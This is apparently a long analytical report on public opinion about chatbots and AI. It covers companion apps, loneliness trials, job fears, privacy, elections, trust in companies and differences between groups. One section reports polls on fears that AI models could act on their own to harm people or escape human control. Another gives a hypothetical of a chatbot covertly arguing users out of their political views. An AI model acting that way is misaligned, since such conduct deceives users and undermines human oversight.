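The public may still be too pessimistic. Readers may take memorable stories about people who fall in love with a chatbot as typical, although only 9% of the companion users Elon surveyed had used AI for romantic chat. But the finding that 72% see no effect on their own relationships is weak evidence against the fear of losing human contact, because people who were losing it gradually would give the same answer at first.

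### Companion products and people who have never used one

Some companies sell chatbots for companionship, and findings about these products may not apply to ChatGPT. Replika, which came out in 2017, gives each user a character with a name and an avatar, and lets the user decide whether it is a friend or a romantic partner. *Chatbots as Social Companions* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2023) surveyed 82 regular Replika users and 135 people in the US and UK who didn't use it. The users rated how harmful or helpful their relationship with the chatbot had been, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 is neutral. The non-users read a description of Replika and rated how it would affect them.

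| Effect on | Users' experience (average) | Non-users' expectation (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Social interactions | 5.2 | 3.9 |
| Relationships with family and friends | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Self-esteem | 5.6 | 4.2 |

Non-users' average ratings of relationships with companion chatbots were all close to neutral, and neutral was their most common answer, so Guingrich and Graziano go too far in writing that non-users viewed these relationships as harmful. Non-users' comments were harsher than their ratings. One wrote, "Artificial. For people with few social skills who cannot make real friends." Many users had turned to Replika after a bereavement or trauma, or because they had few people to talk to. One wrote of not having felt "unloved, uncared for, neglected, nor alone" for nearly two years.

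Both groups could be right about themselves. As Guingrich and Graziano suggest, non-users may have more friendships that time with a chatbot would displace, while a lonely user has less to lose. But the comparison probably makes Replika look better than it is. The researchers recruited its users through a Reddit forum for Replika enthusiasts, and people it had made miserable would mostly have left. Even these users were lukewarm about depending on it a lot (an average of 3.9, compared with 2.3 among non-users).

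People don't always use a chatbot the way its company intended. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat et al., 2026) surveyed 101 ChatGPT users and 101 Replika users, who each spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot, and interviewed 30 heavy users at length. Some confided in ChatGPT, and some used Replika for help with their writing. Users of both liked that the chatbot was always available and patient. Several interviewees had grown deeply attached to a chatbot while denying that it had real human qualities, and struggled to reconcile the relationship with what other people consider normal. One of Elon's respondents described the first of these tensions, saying that "AI doesn’t care about me" but is good at making people feel that it does.

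People can therefore become attached to a general-purpose chatbot, but Manoli and colleagues chose unusually heavy users. Only 8% of the chatbot users Pew surveyed seek companionship, so a typical user's social life is more likely to change because she asks ChatGPT something she would once have asked a friend.

### What trials have measured

Trials can test the expectation that chatbots reduce human contact, but few have compared using a chatbot with not using one. A 2025 trial by Fang and colleagues had no group that abstained, as *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) points out. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial with 183 people, in which daily chats with an AI companion had no overall effect on loneliness compared with playing word games. In the newest randomised study, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*,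 Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for productivity, to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or, in the control group, one day. Compared with the control group, the two-week group became slightly less lonely (by a tenth of a standard deviation) and saw more people in person, but their mood and wider well-being didn't measurably change. Some had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of a chatbot. Two weeks after the break ended, they were still less lonely and said they were using AI less, although the usage records that some of them shared showed no clear difference between the groups. Nor did the groups differ reliably in problematic use, the study's closest measure of dependence. All the evidence on loneliness comes from people who knew which group they were in, and 26% of the control group dropped out,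 compared with 14% of the two-week group. The trial gives modest support to the expectation that chatbots reduce human contact, even among people who don't use them for company, but not to the expectation that they damage mental health.

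## Work: help with tasks and fear for jobs

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, but fewer than one in five workers think technology is likely to eliminate their own job. Many workers say AI already saves them time. "AI and work" covers four expectations: that tasks will get easier, that one's own job will disappear, that there will be fewer jobs overall, and that work will become less satisfying. People can hold almost any combination of these. Nearly all the figures are about AI rather than chatbots, and some of those on job loss also cover robots and other automation.

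### How easier tasks can mean fewer jobs

A hypothetical company employs four accounts clerks for 40 hours a week each, mostly to write to customers about unpaid bills. A chatbot that drafts the letters saves each clerk ten hours a week, or 40 hours in total. Three clerks can now do all the work, so the company doesn't replace the oldest clerk when he retires.

One of the remaining clerks can truthfully say that the chatbot makes her tasks easier, that her own job is safe, and that there will be fewer jobs for clerks. These beliefs are consistent because the hours she saves are why the company needs one fewer clerk. She may also find the work duller if she now spends her days checking letters she used to write.

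She could be wrong about the number of jobs. If the company cut its prices and won enough customers to need a third more letters, it would have work for four clerks again. Economists who doubt that AI will reduce employment often make this kind of argument. Anyone who expects fewer jobs assumes that demand will not grow enough to use up the time saved.

In a CBS News poll in autumn 2025, many Americans expected AI to hurt the US economy, but some thought it could make a job easier to do, if one was available.

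### Easier tasks

Most of the evidence that AI makes tasks easier comes from people's own reports. In Ipsos's 2026 AI Monitor, 62% of workers across 32 countries said AI had saved them time at work in the previous 12 months. The share was 70% among people on higher incomes and 54% in low-income households.

Kemp, in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, describes a Gallup survey of 23,717 US employees in February 2026. Among those whose organisation had adopted AI, 65% said it had improved their productivity and efficiency. Only 41% of employees worked in such an organisation, however, so the 65% amounts to about 27% of all employees. (Some of the others no doubt use a chatbot at work on their own initiative.)

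The result was also 65% in May, according to Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity*. Of the employees who used AI for one or two purposes at work, 45% reported a gain, compared with 90% of those who used it for seven or more. People who find AI helpful will naturally try it on more things, so this doesn't show that an employer could double the benefit by adding uses. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) reports that employees who use AI describe gains in speed and creativity, but are more likely than others to have a good-quality job already.

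Time saved on a task doesn't necessarily make the organisation more productive. An employee who drafts a report in half the time may still wait a week for her manager to approve it. Kemp found that only about one in ten employees in organisations with AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. He also cites studies of firms in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, in which chief executives reported that AI had minimal effects on productivity over the past three years.

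Expectations are more modest than reported experience. An advocacy group on economic policy commissioned Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026), which covers 1,533 Americans who were working or wanted to work. In June, Ipsos asked the 1,309 who had a job which of five statements came closest to their view of how AI would affect their job.

| Expected effect of AI on one's own job | Share of employed Americans |
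|---|---|
| It will replace the job | 6% |
| It will improve the job by helping with some tasks | 34% |
| It will worsen the job by making some tasks harder | 12% |
| It will worsen the job by making it less fulfilling or satisfying | 12% |
| It won't affect the job | 34% |

Nearly half of workers with a college degree expected AI to improve their job, compared with one in five of those with a high school education or less, according to Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* (2026).

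Among employees in the survey who used AI at work at least a few times a month, 51% did so mostly or only by choice and 14% mostly or only because their employer required it. The other third cited a mix of both reasons.

### Worse work

In the Ipsos survey, 24% of workers expected AI to make their job worse without replacing it, and 34% expected it to make their job better. A clerk who expected AI to make work both quicker and duller had to choose between these answers, so the survey probably misses some mixed views.

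Workers were much more pessimistic about work in general. When Ipsos asked them to choose between two statements about the US economy, 67% chose the statement that AI would make the worker experience worse, and 30% chose the statement that AI would improve it. But the pessimistic statement combined two predictions, that AI would eliminate jobs and that it would put more pressure on workers to be productive. Someone who expected fewer but more interesting jobs had no suitable answer, so the 67% is weak evidence that two thirds of workers expect the work itself to get worse.

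When asked who would benefit from widespread use of AI at work, about half of respondents (51%) said mostly or only business owners and executives, 27% said owners and workers equally, and 6% said mostly or only workers. This suggests one reason why people may welcome help with their tasks and still expect working life to get worse. If AI saves a clerk ten hours a week, her employer decides whether she goes home early or takes on a retired colleague's work.

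Some workers like doing the task themselves. Fortune (2026) quotes one who had heard from colleagues that AI could make presentation slides. "I could put my own PowerPoints together," she said, adding that she had taken time to develop the skill. In the same Gallup research, 46% of employees who had AI tools but didn't use them said they preferred their current way of working, according to LatestLY, an Indian news site.

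The fear of losing a job may also make the job worse. In *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, Makridis used repeated Gallup surveys of many of the same workers to compare people with themselves over time. When workers thought technology was at least somewhat likely to eliminate their job, they were less engaged (by 0.20 standard deviations), more burned out (by 0.18) and 4.1 percentage points more likely to be looking for other work than when they didn't. These differences are fairly small, and the cause could run the other way, since a worker who is exhausted or whose company is in trouble may become more pessimistic about technology.

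### Losing one's own job

In Gallup's February 2026 survey, 18% of US employees thought it very or somewhat likely that their current job would be eliminated within five years because of "new technology, automation, robots or AI", up from 15% in 2025. The survey's margin of error was 0.9 points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the 18% thought it only somewhat likely, since about 3% to 4% of workers have called losing their job "very likely" in most of Gallup's surveys since 2023. Among employees of organisations that had adopted AI, 23% thought it very or somewhat likely.

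Different questions produce very different figures. Only 6% told Ipsos that AI "will replace" their job, but that wording is stronger than calling the job's loss somewhat likely, and it doesn't mention robots. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that in August, 27% of workers told Gallup they worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. People can worry about losing a job without thinking it likely, so the 27% doesn't contradict the 18%. The seven-point rise is also less certain than it looks, because Gallup (2026) interviewed only 507 employed people for that survey.

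The fear is more common when the question also covers people's households. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports that in June, 53% of Americans feared that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work. Some increase is expected because the question covers more people. If 18% of workers think they are likely to lose their job, and partners' answers are unrelated, about 33% of couples with two jobs include at least one such worker. The rest of the difference probably comes from the wording, since people can fear that something could happen without thinking it likely.

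Internationally, workers were less confident even before the latest American increase. In a spring 2025 Ipsos survey of 30 countries, reproduced by Stanford HAI, 11% thought AI was very likely to replace their current job within five years, about a quarter thought this somewhat likely, and 56% thought it unlikely.

Makridis found that employees who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely to fear losing their job as those who used it a few times a month or year. Frequent users tend to work in occupations where AI can do more, but they have also seen it do parts of their own work. Fear was lower among employees who felt respected at work or believed their organisation cared about their well-being, especially if they used AI often.

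### Fewer jobs in general

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, whatever time frame pollsters give them. A Fox News poll reported by LatestLY asked about the next five years, Bentley-Gallup about the next ten, and Pew about the next 20. CBS News (2026) gave no time frame and asked whether AI would increase, decrease or have no impact on the number of jobs available in the US.

| Horizon | Respondents in 2026 | Fewer jobs | More jobs |
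|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | Registered voters, March | 60% | – |
| Ten years | 3,270 adults, May | 79% | 6% |
| 20 years | 3,488 adults, June | 71% | 5% |
| None given | 2,064 adults, May | 65% | 18% |

The 20-year figure is lower than the ten-year one mainly because Pew Research Center allowed people to say they were not sure, and 14% did. Of those who gave a definite answer, 83% expected fewer jobs. The figure of 6% expecting more jobs comes from Semafor's account of the Bentley-Gallup survey. It is unclear why CBS News found three times as many people expecting more jobs. Its published results have no category for undecided people, some of whom may have guessed.

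Pessimism about jobs has grown. In Pew's surveys, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Gallup recorded a rise from 73% to 79% in one year, and from 62% to 75% among adults under 30. The Quinnipiac University Poll found the largest increase, with the share of adults expecting fewer job opportunities rising from 56% in April 2025 to seven in ten in March 2026. More recently, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported from a September poll that Americans were optimistic about scientific advances but concerned that AI may take jobs.

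*Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports on an October survey in which more than 7,300 adults expected AI to make the economy grow but not to add jobs. In February, however, YouGov found that 45% expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on the economy and only 16% a mostly positive one. Both findings make sense if people judge the economy by whether they can find work as well as by how much it produces.

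In October, about eight in ten adults thought it was extremely or very important for the government to protect the country's workforce as AI develops, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

### Bias or arithmetic

Although 79% of adults expect fewer jobs, only 18% of workers think their own is likely to disappear, so most people seem to assume that someone else will lose out. This may be unrealistic optimism, but the figures are not enough to show that it is.

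One reason is that the two questions set different thresholds. Someone who expects even a slight fall in the number of jobs should answer "fewer", but she should call losing her own job likely only if she thinks the chance is substantial. In the earlier example, where one of ten people would lose her job, all ten could expect fewer jobs while each thought she would probably keep her own.

If that 18% of workers all lost their jobs and found no others, unemployment would be far above the 10% that the US reached after the 2008 financial crisis. But a job that is "somewhat likely" to go may survive, and some workers who feel safe will turn out to be wrong. The rough calculation in the table allows for both. The numbers of workers are based on Gallup's results from 2025 and 2026, including its finding that half of workers in 2025 considered losing their job "not at all likely" (The Philadelphia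 Inquirer, 2026). The chances of job loss are assumptions.

| Answer about losing one's own job | Workers out of 100 | Assumed chance | Expected jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 4 | 80% | 3.2 |
| Somewhat likely | 14 | 60% | 8.4 |
| Less likely | 32 | 15% | 4.8 |
| Not at all likely | 50 | 2% | 1.0 |
| All workers | 100 | | 17.4 |

With much lower chances (60%, 30%, 5% and zero), the total would still be about eight jobs in 100. So workers' answers about themselves imply that technology will eliminate between a twelfth and a sixth of existing jobs within five years. That fits the belief that there will be fewer jobs overall, provided new jobs don't make up for the loss.

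The polls also asked about different time periods. Fox News and Gallup both asked about five years, and their results differ by 42 points. The gap is 61 points between Gallup's question about people's own jobs and Bentley-Gallup's about the number of US jobs. The number of jobs can also fall without anyone being dismissed, as it did in the accounts office, where all three remaining clerks could correctly tell Gallup that their jobs were safe.

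None of this rules out bias. Pollsters could test for it by asking workers for the percentage chance that they will lose their own job, and then the percentage of jobs like theirs that will disappear. If the first answer were much lower on average, workers would be underrating their own risk or overrating everyone else's. For now, the best evidence that they aren't simply in denial comes from Makridis, who compared their fears with their occupation's exposure, meaning how many of its tasks a generative AI model can do at least as well as a person. Workers in more exposed occupations were more likely to fear for their jobs. They seem to know roughly who is most at risk, but they may still misjudge the size of the risk.

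### Which occupations people think are at risk

Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024 for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The two groups largely agreed about how AI would affect several occupations. Nearly three quarters of each expected AI to lead to fewer jobs for cashiers over the next 20 years, about six in ten expected fewer for journalists, and about half expected fewer for software engineers.

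Experts and the public disagreed most about truck drivers. Roughly six in ten experts expected fewer jobs for them, but only about a third of the public did. Experts were also more likely to expect fewer jobs for lawyers. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who agrees with the experts, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own. He could imagine self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway day and night.

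The experts were nevertheless less pessimistic about employment as a whole. Stanford HAI reports that 39% of them expected fewer jobs in total and 19% expected more, compared with 64% and 5% of the public. Experts were also more likely to expect AI to have a positive impact on how people do their jobs (73%, compared with 23% of the public). Their views are consistent, because AI could replace many truck drivers without reducing total employment if other jobs appear. But Pew chose its experts from people who had written or presented work at AI conferences. They may be good judges of when trucks will be able to drive themselves, but they have no special knowledge of whether displaced drivers will find work.

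Unlike self-driving vehicles, chatbots threaten journalists, lawyers and office staff more than truck drivers. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes research that identified 6.1 million US workers who are both heavily exposed to AI and less equipped to adapt. Many do administrative and clerical work, about 86% are women, and they tend to be older and to live in smaller cities. A software engineer may be just as exposed as a clerk, but is likely to have more savings and more choice of other work.

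### Employment so far

Employment data partly support fears about young workers but do not show a general loss of jobs. In *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. This doesn't mean that 19% of young people's jobs have disappeared, because the gap also widens when people choose different jobs. If a graduate who would have become a programmer becomes a nurse instead, employment falls in the exposed group and rises in the other, but total employment stays the same.

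The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) similarly found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, but the total number of people employed had not discernibly fallen. This is consistent with employers leaving vacancies unfilled rather than dismissing staff. The timing fits the launch of ChatGPT, but rising interest rates in 2022 could also have discouraged hiring.

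Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' report on its study in November 2026. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. A general slowdown would hurt young people even without AI, because they are the ones looking for a first job. Employers in Canada and the United States may have behaved differently, so the Canadian result doesn't refute the American one, but it gives good reason not to blame every fall in youth hiring on chatbots.

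Workers' own accounts are no more conclusive. Revell (2026) reports in *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off* that only 1% of laid-off workers in a Gallup survey named AI or automation as the main reason. Many blamed restructuring, cost-cutting or the elimination of their role, but HR Dive quotes Gallup's warning that AI may have influenced such decisions without the workers being told. Kemp gives figures for organisations with at least 10,000 employees. In organisations that had adopted AI, 33% of employees reported staff cuts and 30% reported expansion, compared with 23% and 36% in those that had not. AI could have caused the difference, but the large companies that adopt it may also be in industries that were shrinking anyway.

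The studies therefore can't confirm the public's main expectation, that AI will reduce the total number of jobs. It is also too early to refute it, because most of the surveys asked about the next five to 20 years and ChatGPT has been available for only four. The best-supported fear so far is that young people will find it harder to get started in occupations exposed to AI. Surveys about people's own jobs are poorly suited to detecting this, because Gallup asks only employees, which leaves out people who never got a first job.

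## Society: privacy, public information, power and shared benefits

Fair elections, honest news and medical knowledge are shared goods. People can't protect them just by using chatbots sensibly, and changes to them affect even people who never use a chatbot. Americans mostly expect AI to damage these goods, though they are much more hopeful about medicine and science. Nearly all the polls are about AI in general, and they measure expectations or worries rather than experience.

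In a survey of 2,519 people by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 48.6% said AI was very or extremely risky for society, 34.7% said so for the average American, and 24.1% said so for themselves. Unrealistic optimism about their own lives could explain why people rated the average American's risk higher than their own. It can't explain the larger gap between society and the average American, because neither answer is about the respondent. Some people must think that AI endangers shared things more than it endangers a typical person's life, or that it will hurt a minority badly. By contrast, about a quarter thought AI was very or extremely beneficial at each of the three levels.

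### What Americans expected in 2023

Elon University's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence by 2040* (2024) provides an early baseline. In October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT launched, Ipsos asked a probability sample of 1,021 US adults how AI would affect 15 areas of life by 2040. The questionnaire described AI as technology that performs human tasks "such as understanding language and answering questions", which roughly describes a chatbot. The table shows ten of the areas.

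| Area | More positive | More negative | Not sure | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 5% | 66% | 17% | −61 |
| Politics and elections | 7% | 51% | 24% | −44 |
| Basic human rights | 8% | 41% | 28% | −33 |
| Civility in society | 7% | 40% | 27% | −33 |
| Reducing wealth inequality | 8% | 37% | 30% | −29 |
| Primary and secondary schools | 24% | 34% | 21% | −10 |
| Colleges and universities | 24% | 34% | 22% | −10 |
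| Access to accurate information | 29% | 30% | 19% | −1 |
| Environmental protection | 22% | 23% | 29% | −1 |
| Health care | 36% | 22% | 21% | +14 |

Of the 15 areas, only health care and day-to-day work tasks (+2) had positive scores. Privacy had the lowest score and the largest share of people expecting an impact "far more negative than positive" (43%). Later polls word their questions differently, so they can show whether the same areas still worry people, but not exactly how far opinion has moved.

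### Personal data

Privacy still worries people. In February 2026, 71% of US adults told Gottfried and colleagues that AI would make their personal information less secure, while 3% said more secure, 10% expected little difference and 16% were unsure. This result is slightly worse than Elon's, but it concerns security, which is narrower than privacy. If a company protects its records perfectly but reads every conversation, its customers may not feel they have much privacy.

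Only 31% of the same respondents expected AI to have a mainly negative impact on them personally. So at least 40% of adults expect their information to become less secure but don't expect AI to be bad for them overall. They may think the benefits are worth the risk, or feel that companies already have most of their data.

Kieslich and colleagues counted privacy violations as harm to individuals, because the victim in the stories is usually a user. One participant warned that what people tell a chatbot "ultimately belongs to someone else". But privacy is partly a shared good. If a woman asks a chatbot how to help her brother with his gambling debts, the company gets information about the brother even if he avoids chatbots himself.

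### Public information and elections

The even split in Elon's poll on access to accurate information is compatible with the pessimism about elections, since a voter may find it easier to look up a candidate's record and still expect fake videos to mislead other voters. Most chatbot users also told Pew that chatbots keep them better informed, but this is not evidence about the quality of public debate.

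Misinformation comes up often in the stories about harm to society. One writer recalled "fake news" in past US elections and could "only see that problem getting worse". One or two others described a general loss of trust. That would be a separate harm, because people who can't tell which reports are genuine may stop believing true ones.

Later polls also show unease about politics, though their figures aren't directly comparable with Elon's. The Reuters Institute's score for politicians' use of generative AI (−13) was much less negative than Elon's −44, but it covered people's own dealings with politicians rather than elections.

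*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a Swedish survey that asked about democracy more directly. The survey went to a random sample of 4,046 adults, of whom 1,026 answered online or on paper between June and October 2024. Respondents said whether AI would lead to each of six major developments and, if so, when. Of these respondents, 38.7% said it would lead to a major deterioration of democracy. People who expected only slight damage had to answer "will not", so this figure probably understates how many were pessimistic. Three quarters of those invited did not take part, and people interested in AI may have been more willing to answer.

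### Hidden and open persuasion

A chatbot might damage democracy by quietly changing its users' opinions. For example, a company's chatbot could argue against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic comes up, without telling them that it is trying to change their minds.

This chatbot might have little influence on someone who mostly asks for recipes and help with spreadsheets, because it would have few chances to bring up economic policy. A hidden campaign on a subject that people discuss every day might have more influence.

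Even a small effect can matter if it reaches enough people. Suppose that half of an electorate of one million use the same chatbot, and that it persuades 1% of them to switch from one party to the other. Those 5,000 voters would change the margin by 10,000 votes, or one percentage point of the electorate, because each switch takes a vote from one party and gives it to the other. That would change the result only if the election were very close. The example also assumes that people who change their opinion also change their vote, which is often untrue when the opinion concerns a single policy.

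A campaign could also use a chatbot to persuade people openly, in conversations about a single policy. But voters who know a chatbot is trying to persuade them can end the conversation, and they will hear from the other side too. The effect of one conversation may also fade before polling day. Fake news and a general loss of trust could do harm even if chatbots changed nobody's mind about a policy.

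### Power, inequality and civility

Many Americans suspect that AI companies want power. In May 2026, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults whether AI companies and developers were trying to encourage AI's use for each of four purposes. 78% said yes to giving themselves more power, 78% to replacing human workers, 71% to making scientific and medical advances, and 68% to making tasks easier. At least 49% therefore said yes to both power and scientific and medical advances. The question was about motives, so people who said that companies want power may not expect them to gain it.

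Few people trust the companies to use such power well. In September, 74% of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they had not much trust or none in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. In March, three quarters had said that businesses were not open enough about their use of AI (Quinnipiac University, 2026).

People want the government to restrain the companies but doubt that it can. In a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Yet Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, complained to Ortutay and Sanders that the government would let AI companies "do whatever they want".

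The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked Americans who should decide how such AI develops. Respondents ranked technology companies fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific bodies. The institute has an interest in this result, but the result is consistent with the distrust that other pollsters have found. It also suggests that people who have a low opinion of the government's record on AI may still prefer a public regulator to the companies.

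Expectations about inequality are harder to interpret. Elon asked about AI's impact on "reducing wealth inequalities", so people who expected more inequality had to call the impact negative. Some may have misunderstood, and more people answered "not sure" to this question than to any of the other 14. Still, pessimists outnumbered optimists by more than four to one. Among the Swedes, 40.3% expected AI to bring a major improvement in living standards. Both results can hold, because everybody can become richer while the rich gain most. Ipsos found that many American workers expect AI at work to benefit mainly owners and executives.

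Civility is an even vaguer term. The patience and politeness that users often praise in chatbots won't necessarily make people treat one another better. In the poll, the 40% who expected AI to make society less civil weren't asked why. Some may have been thinking of online abuse, and others of weaker bonds between people.

### Losing control of AI

By the autumn of 2026, many Americans worried that AI might escape human control. In September, CBS News found that most were worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. In a Quinnipiac poll that month, which followed public warnings about rogue AI agents, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI might threaten human survival. In an October Associated Press-NORC poll reported by Ortutay and Sanders, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human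 control. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said so of competing with China.

Far fewer people predict that humans will lose control. Among the Swedes surveyed in 2024, 33.9% said that AI would lead to superintelligent machines beyond human control. Americans two years later may well be more pessimistic, but the questions also differ. Someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance of catastrophe has good reason to be very concerned, but should still answer that it won't happen.

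Fewer Swedes (28.4%) expected computers or robots that could do every type of job as well as humans. At least one person in 20 seems to expect a machine too clever to control but not one that can do every type of job. These answers can be consistent, because a computer program might outwit its makers without being able to repair a roof. But some people may also have answered from a general sense of threat rather than a definite idea of what such a machine could do.

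In Elon's 2023 poll, 31% said people can design AI that consistently makes decisions in people's best interest in complex situations, 31% said they cannot, and 38% were not sure. Such uncertainty probably helps explain why so many Americans want to slow AI down without giving it up. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 30% said companies should stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, while 47% preferred to slow development.

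### Medicine and science

People have much higher hopes for medicine. Fors Connolly and colleagues found that 82.6% of Swedes expected AI to produce major medical breakthroughs, about twice the share for any other development on the survey's list. Respondents typically expected these breakthroughs within six to ten years, but thought AI that can do every job was more than 20 years away.

Americans are hopeful too, especially about research. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, and 57% expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research over ten years, while 16% expected a negative one. But 42% expected AI's overall impact to be negative, so at least 26% expected AI to do harm overall without expecting it to harm medical research.

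People are more enthusiastic about AI in medical research than in treatment. In April 2025, 59% of Americans told Quinnipiac University (2025) that AI would do more good than harm for medical advances, and 24% said more harm. Eleven months later, Quinnipiac's net score for health care was −2. Health care also includes waiting rooms, insurers and conversations with doctors, so the lower score shouldn't be read as a collapse in hope. A patient may welcome a drug that AI helped to discover and still want a person to explain the diagnosis.

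The Swedish study also shows how hopes for medicine relate to fears for democracy. It used latent class analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of people with similar patterns of answers. The table gives the estimated share of each group that expected each development.

| Expected development | Optimists (47% of respondents) | Ambivalents (42%) | Sceptics (11%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical breakthroughs | 96% | 81% | 33% |
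| Much better living standards | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Mass unemployment | 21% | 70% | 8% |
| Serious harm to democracy | 14% | 69% | 28% |

About three quarters of the Swedes who expected serious harm to democracy were in the ambivalent group, and most of that group also expected medical breakthroughs. Across all three groups, roughly 31% of respondents expected both, which is about four in five of those who feared for democracy. Hope for medicine is therefore a poor sign of general optimism about AI. The sceptics mostly doubt that AI will change much in either direction.

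### Why so few stories describe a benefit to society

When a poll mentions medicine or science, most people expect AI to help. But only five of the 106 stories that Kieslich and colleagues collected included any benefit to society, and none of the benefits they list from those five is a medical or scientific discovery.

One reason is that the polls and stories are about different kinds of AI. To a poll respondent, AI may mean software that predicts the structure of proteins or examines scans. The story writers had just read about a chatbot that summarises texts and schedules appointments. When Mun and colleagues described a more powerful system, participants suggested far more uses that would help society. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Elon's poll described AI in terms that fit a chatbot and hope still outweighed fear for health care, although some respondents may have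 paid little attention to the description.

Prompting also matters, because a list reminds people of benefits they might not have thought of. When Anthropic interviewed Claude users and asked an open question about their main hope, few named solving society's problems. But the story writers had no list of benefits or harms, and 26 of them still described a harm to society. The lack of prompting can explain why most stories leave society out, but not why harms to society outnumber benefits by five to one.

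That imbalance makes more sense if people think of a chatbot as a private tool. Users benefit from their own chatbots, while much of the harm comes from how employers, companies and strangers use theirs. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* offers some indirect support. In that survey, 72% of US adults had used at least one major AI tool, but people were far less comfortable with AI making decisions about them than with using it themselves. The support is indirect because being comfortable with AI isn't the same as expecting to benefit from it.

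The way the researchers sorted the stories probably added to the imbalance. If a chatbot spots a character's illness in time, the benefit counts as individual, even though the same chatbot could do this for millions of patients. Nine stories were about medicine, and their hopeful endings would mostly have counted as individual benefits. Mass unemployment is easier to portray as affecting everybody.

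Most of the puzzle probably arises because AI in general and chatbots are different things, and because people see chatbots as private tools. Someone who expects AI to discover new drugs needn't expect ChatGPT to do it, and someone who enjoys using ChatGPT may never have thought about what it could do for society.

### Would safer chatbots be enough?

A chatbot can cause harm by malfunctioning, as when it tells a patient to take the wrong dose, or by doing what its owner intends, as when it writes thousands of convincing false news stories on request. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Since 73% of all respondents were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, at least a quarter of adults had that concern and still worried more about human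 misuse.

Kieslich and colleagues argue that making AI safer will not address this sort of fear. A chatbot that does its job well can still lead to job losses, concentrated power and declining skills. Greater reliability might even make these harms worse, since an employer has more reason to replace clerks with a chatbot that makes no mistakes. The researchers say that laws such as the European Union's AI Act focus first on making the technology safe and trustworthy. They also want governments to invest in people's skills and give the public more control over how organisations use AI. In support, they say that most of their writers weren't worried about malfunctions, though the study's counts don't show this. But their argument requires only that some of the harms people fear don't depend on the chatbot malfunctioning.

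Safety work addresses deliberate misuse as well as malfunctions. Companies train chatbots to refuse requests for help with fraud or other crimes, which can prevent some misuse. The AI Act also bans some uses of the technology outright, including some kinds of social scoring.

This is a fair reply when the danger comes from a customer with bad intentions. It is much less convincing when the danger is the company that trained the chatbot, because that company decides what the chatbot will refuse. It also doesn't help with job losses, since an employer can replace half the staff with a chatbot without breaking any law or asking the chatbot for anything harmful.

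In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. The question didn't specify whether the standards would cover how organisations use AI or only how the models behave. In the October poll for the Associated Press, about as many people wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control. Safer models might help keep AI under human control, but protecting workers would take decisions about wages, training and dismissal that chatbot developers can't build into a model.

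## How expectations differ between people and countries

Upper-income and Asian Americans expect AI to do them more good than harm. Young adults, women and people on lower incomes expect more harm than good, and young adults have become much more pessimistic since 2024. People in most other countries feel better about AI than Americans do, and AI specialists are far more hopeful than the American public. Nearly all these figures measure expectations or feelings about AI in general, but the American figures on use are about chatbots.

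### Groups of Americans

In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues surveyed enough people to allow comparisons between groups. The table shows the share of each group who ever use a chatbot, and net scores calculated from what the group expected of AI over 20 years.

| Group | Use a chatbot | Net score: self | Net score: society | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 49% | −8 | −24 | 16 |
| Men | 50% | +2 | −14 | 16 |
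| Women | 47% | −16 | −32 | 16 |
| Ages 18–29 | 66% | −17 | −34 | 17 |
| Ages 30–49 | 61% | −4 | −22 | 18 |
| Ages 50–64 | 42% | −4 | −20 | 16 |
| Ages 65 and over | 23% | −11 | −20 | 9 |
| Lower income | 41% | −15 | −26 | 11 |
| Middle income | 49% | −10 | −26 | 16 |
| Upper income | 66% | +10 | −10 | 20 |
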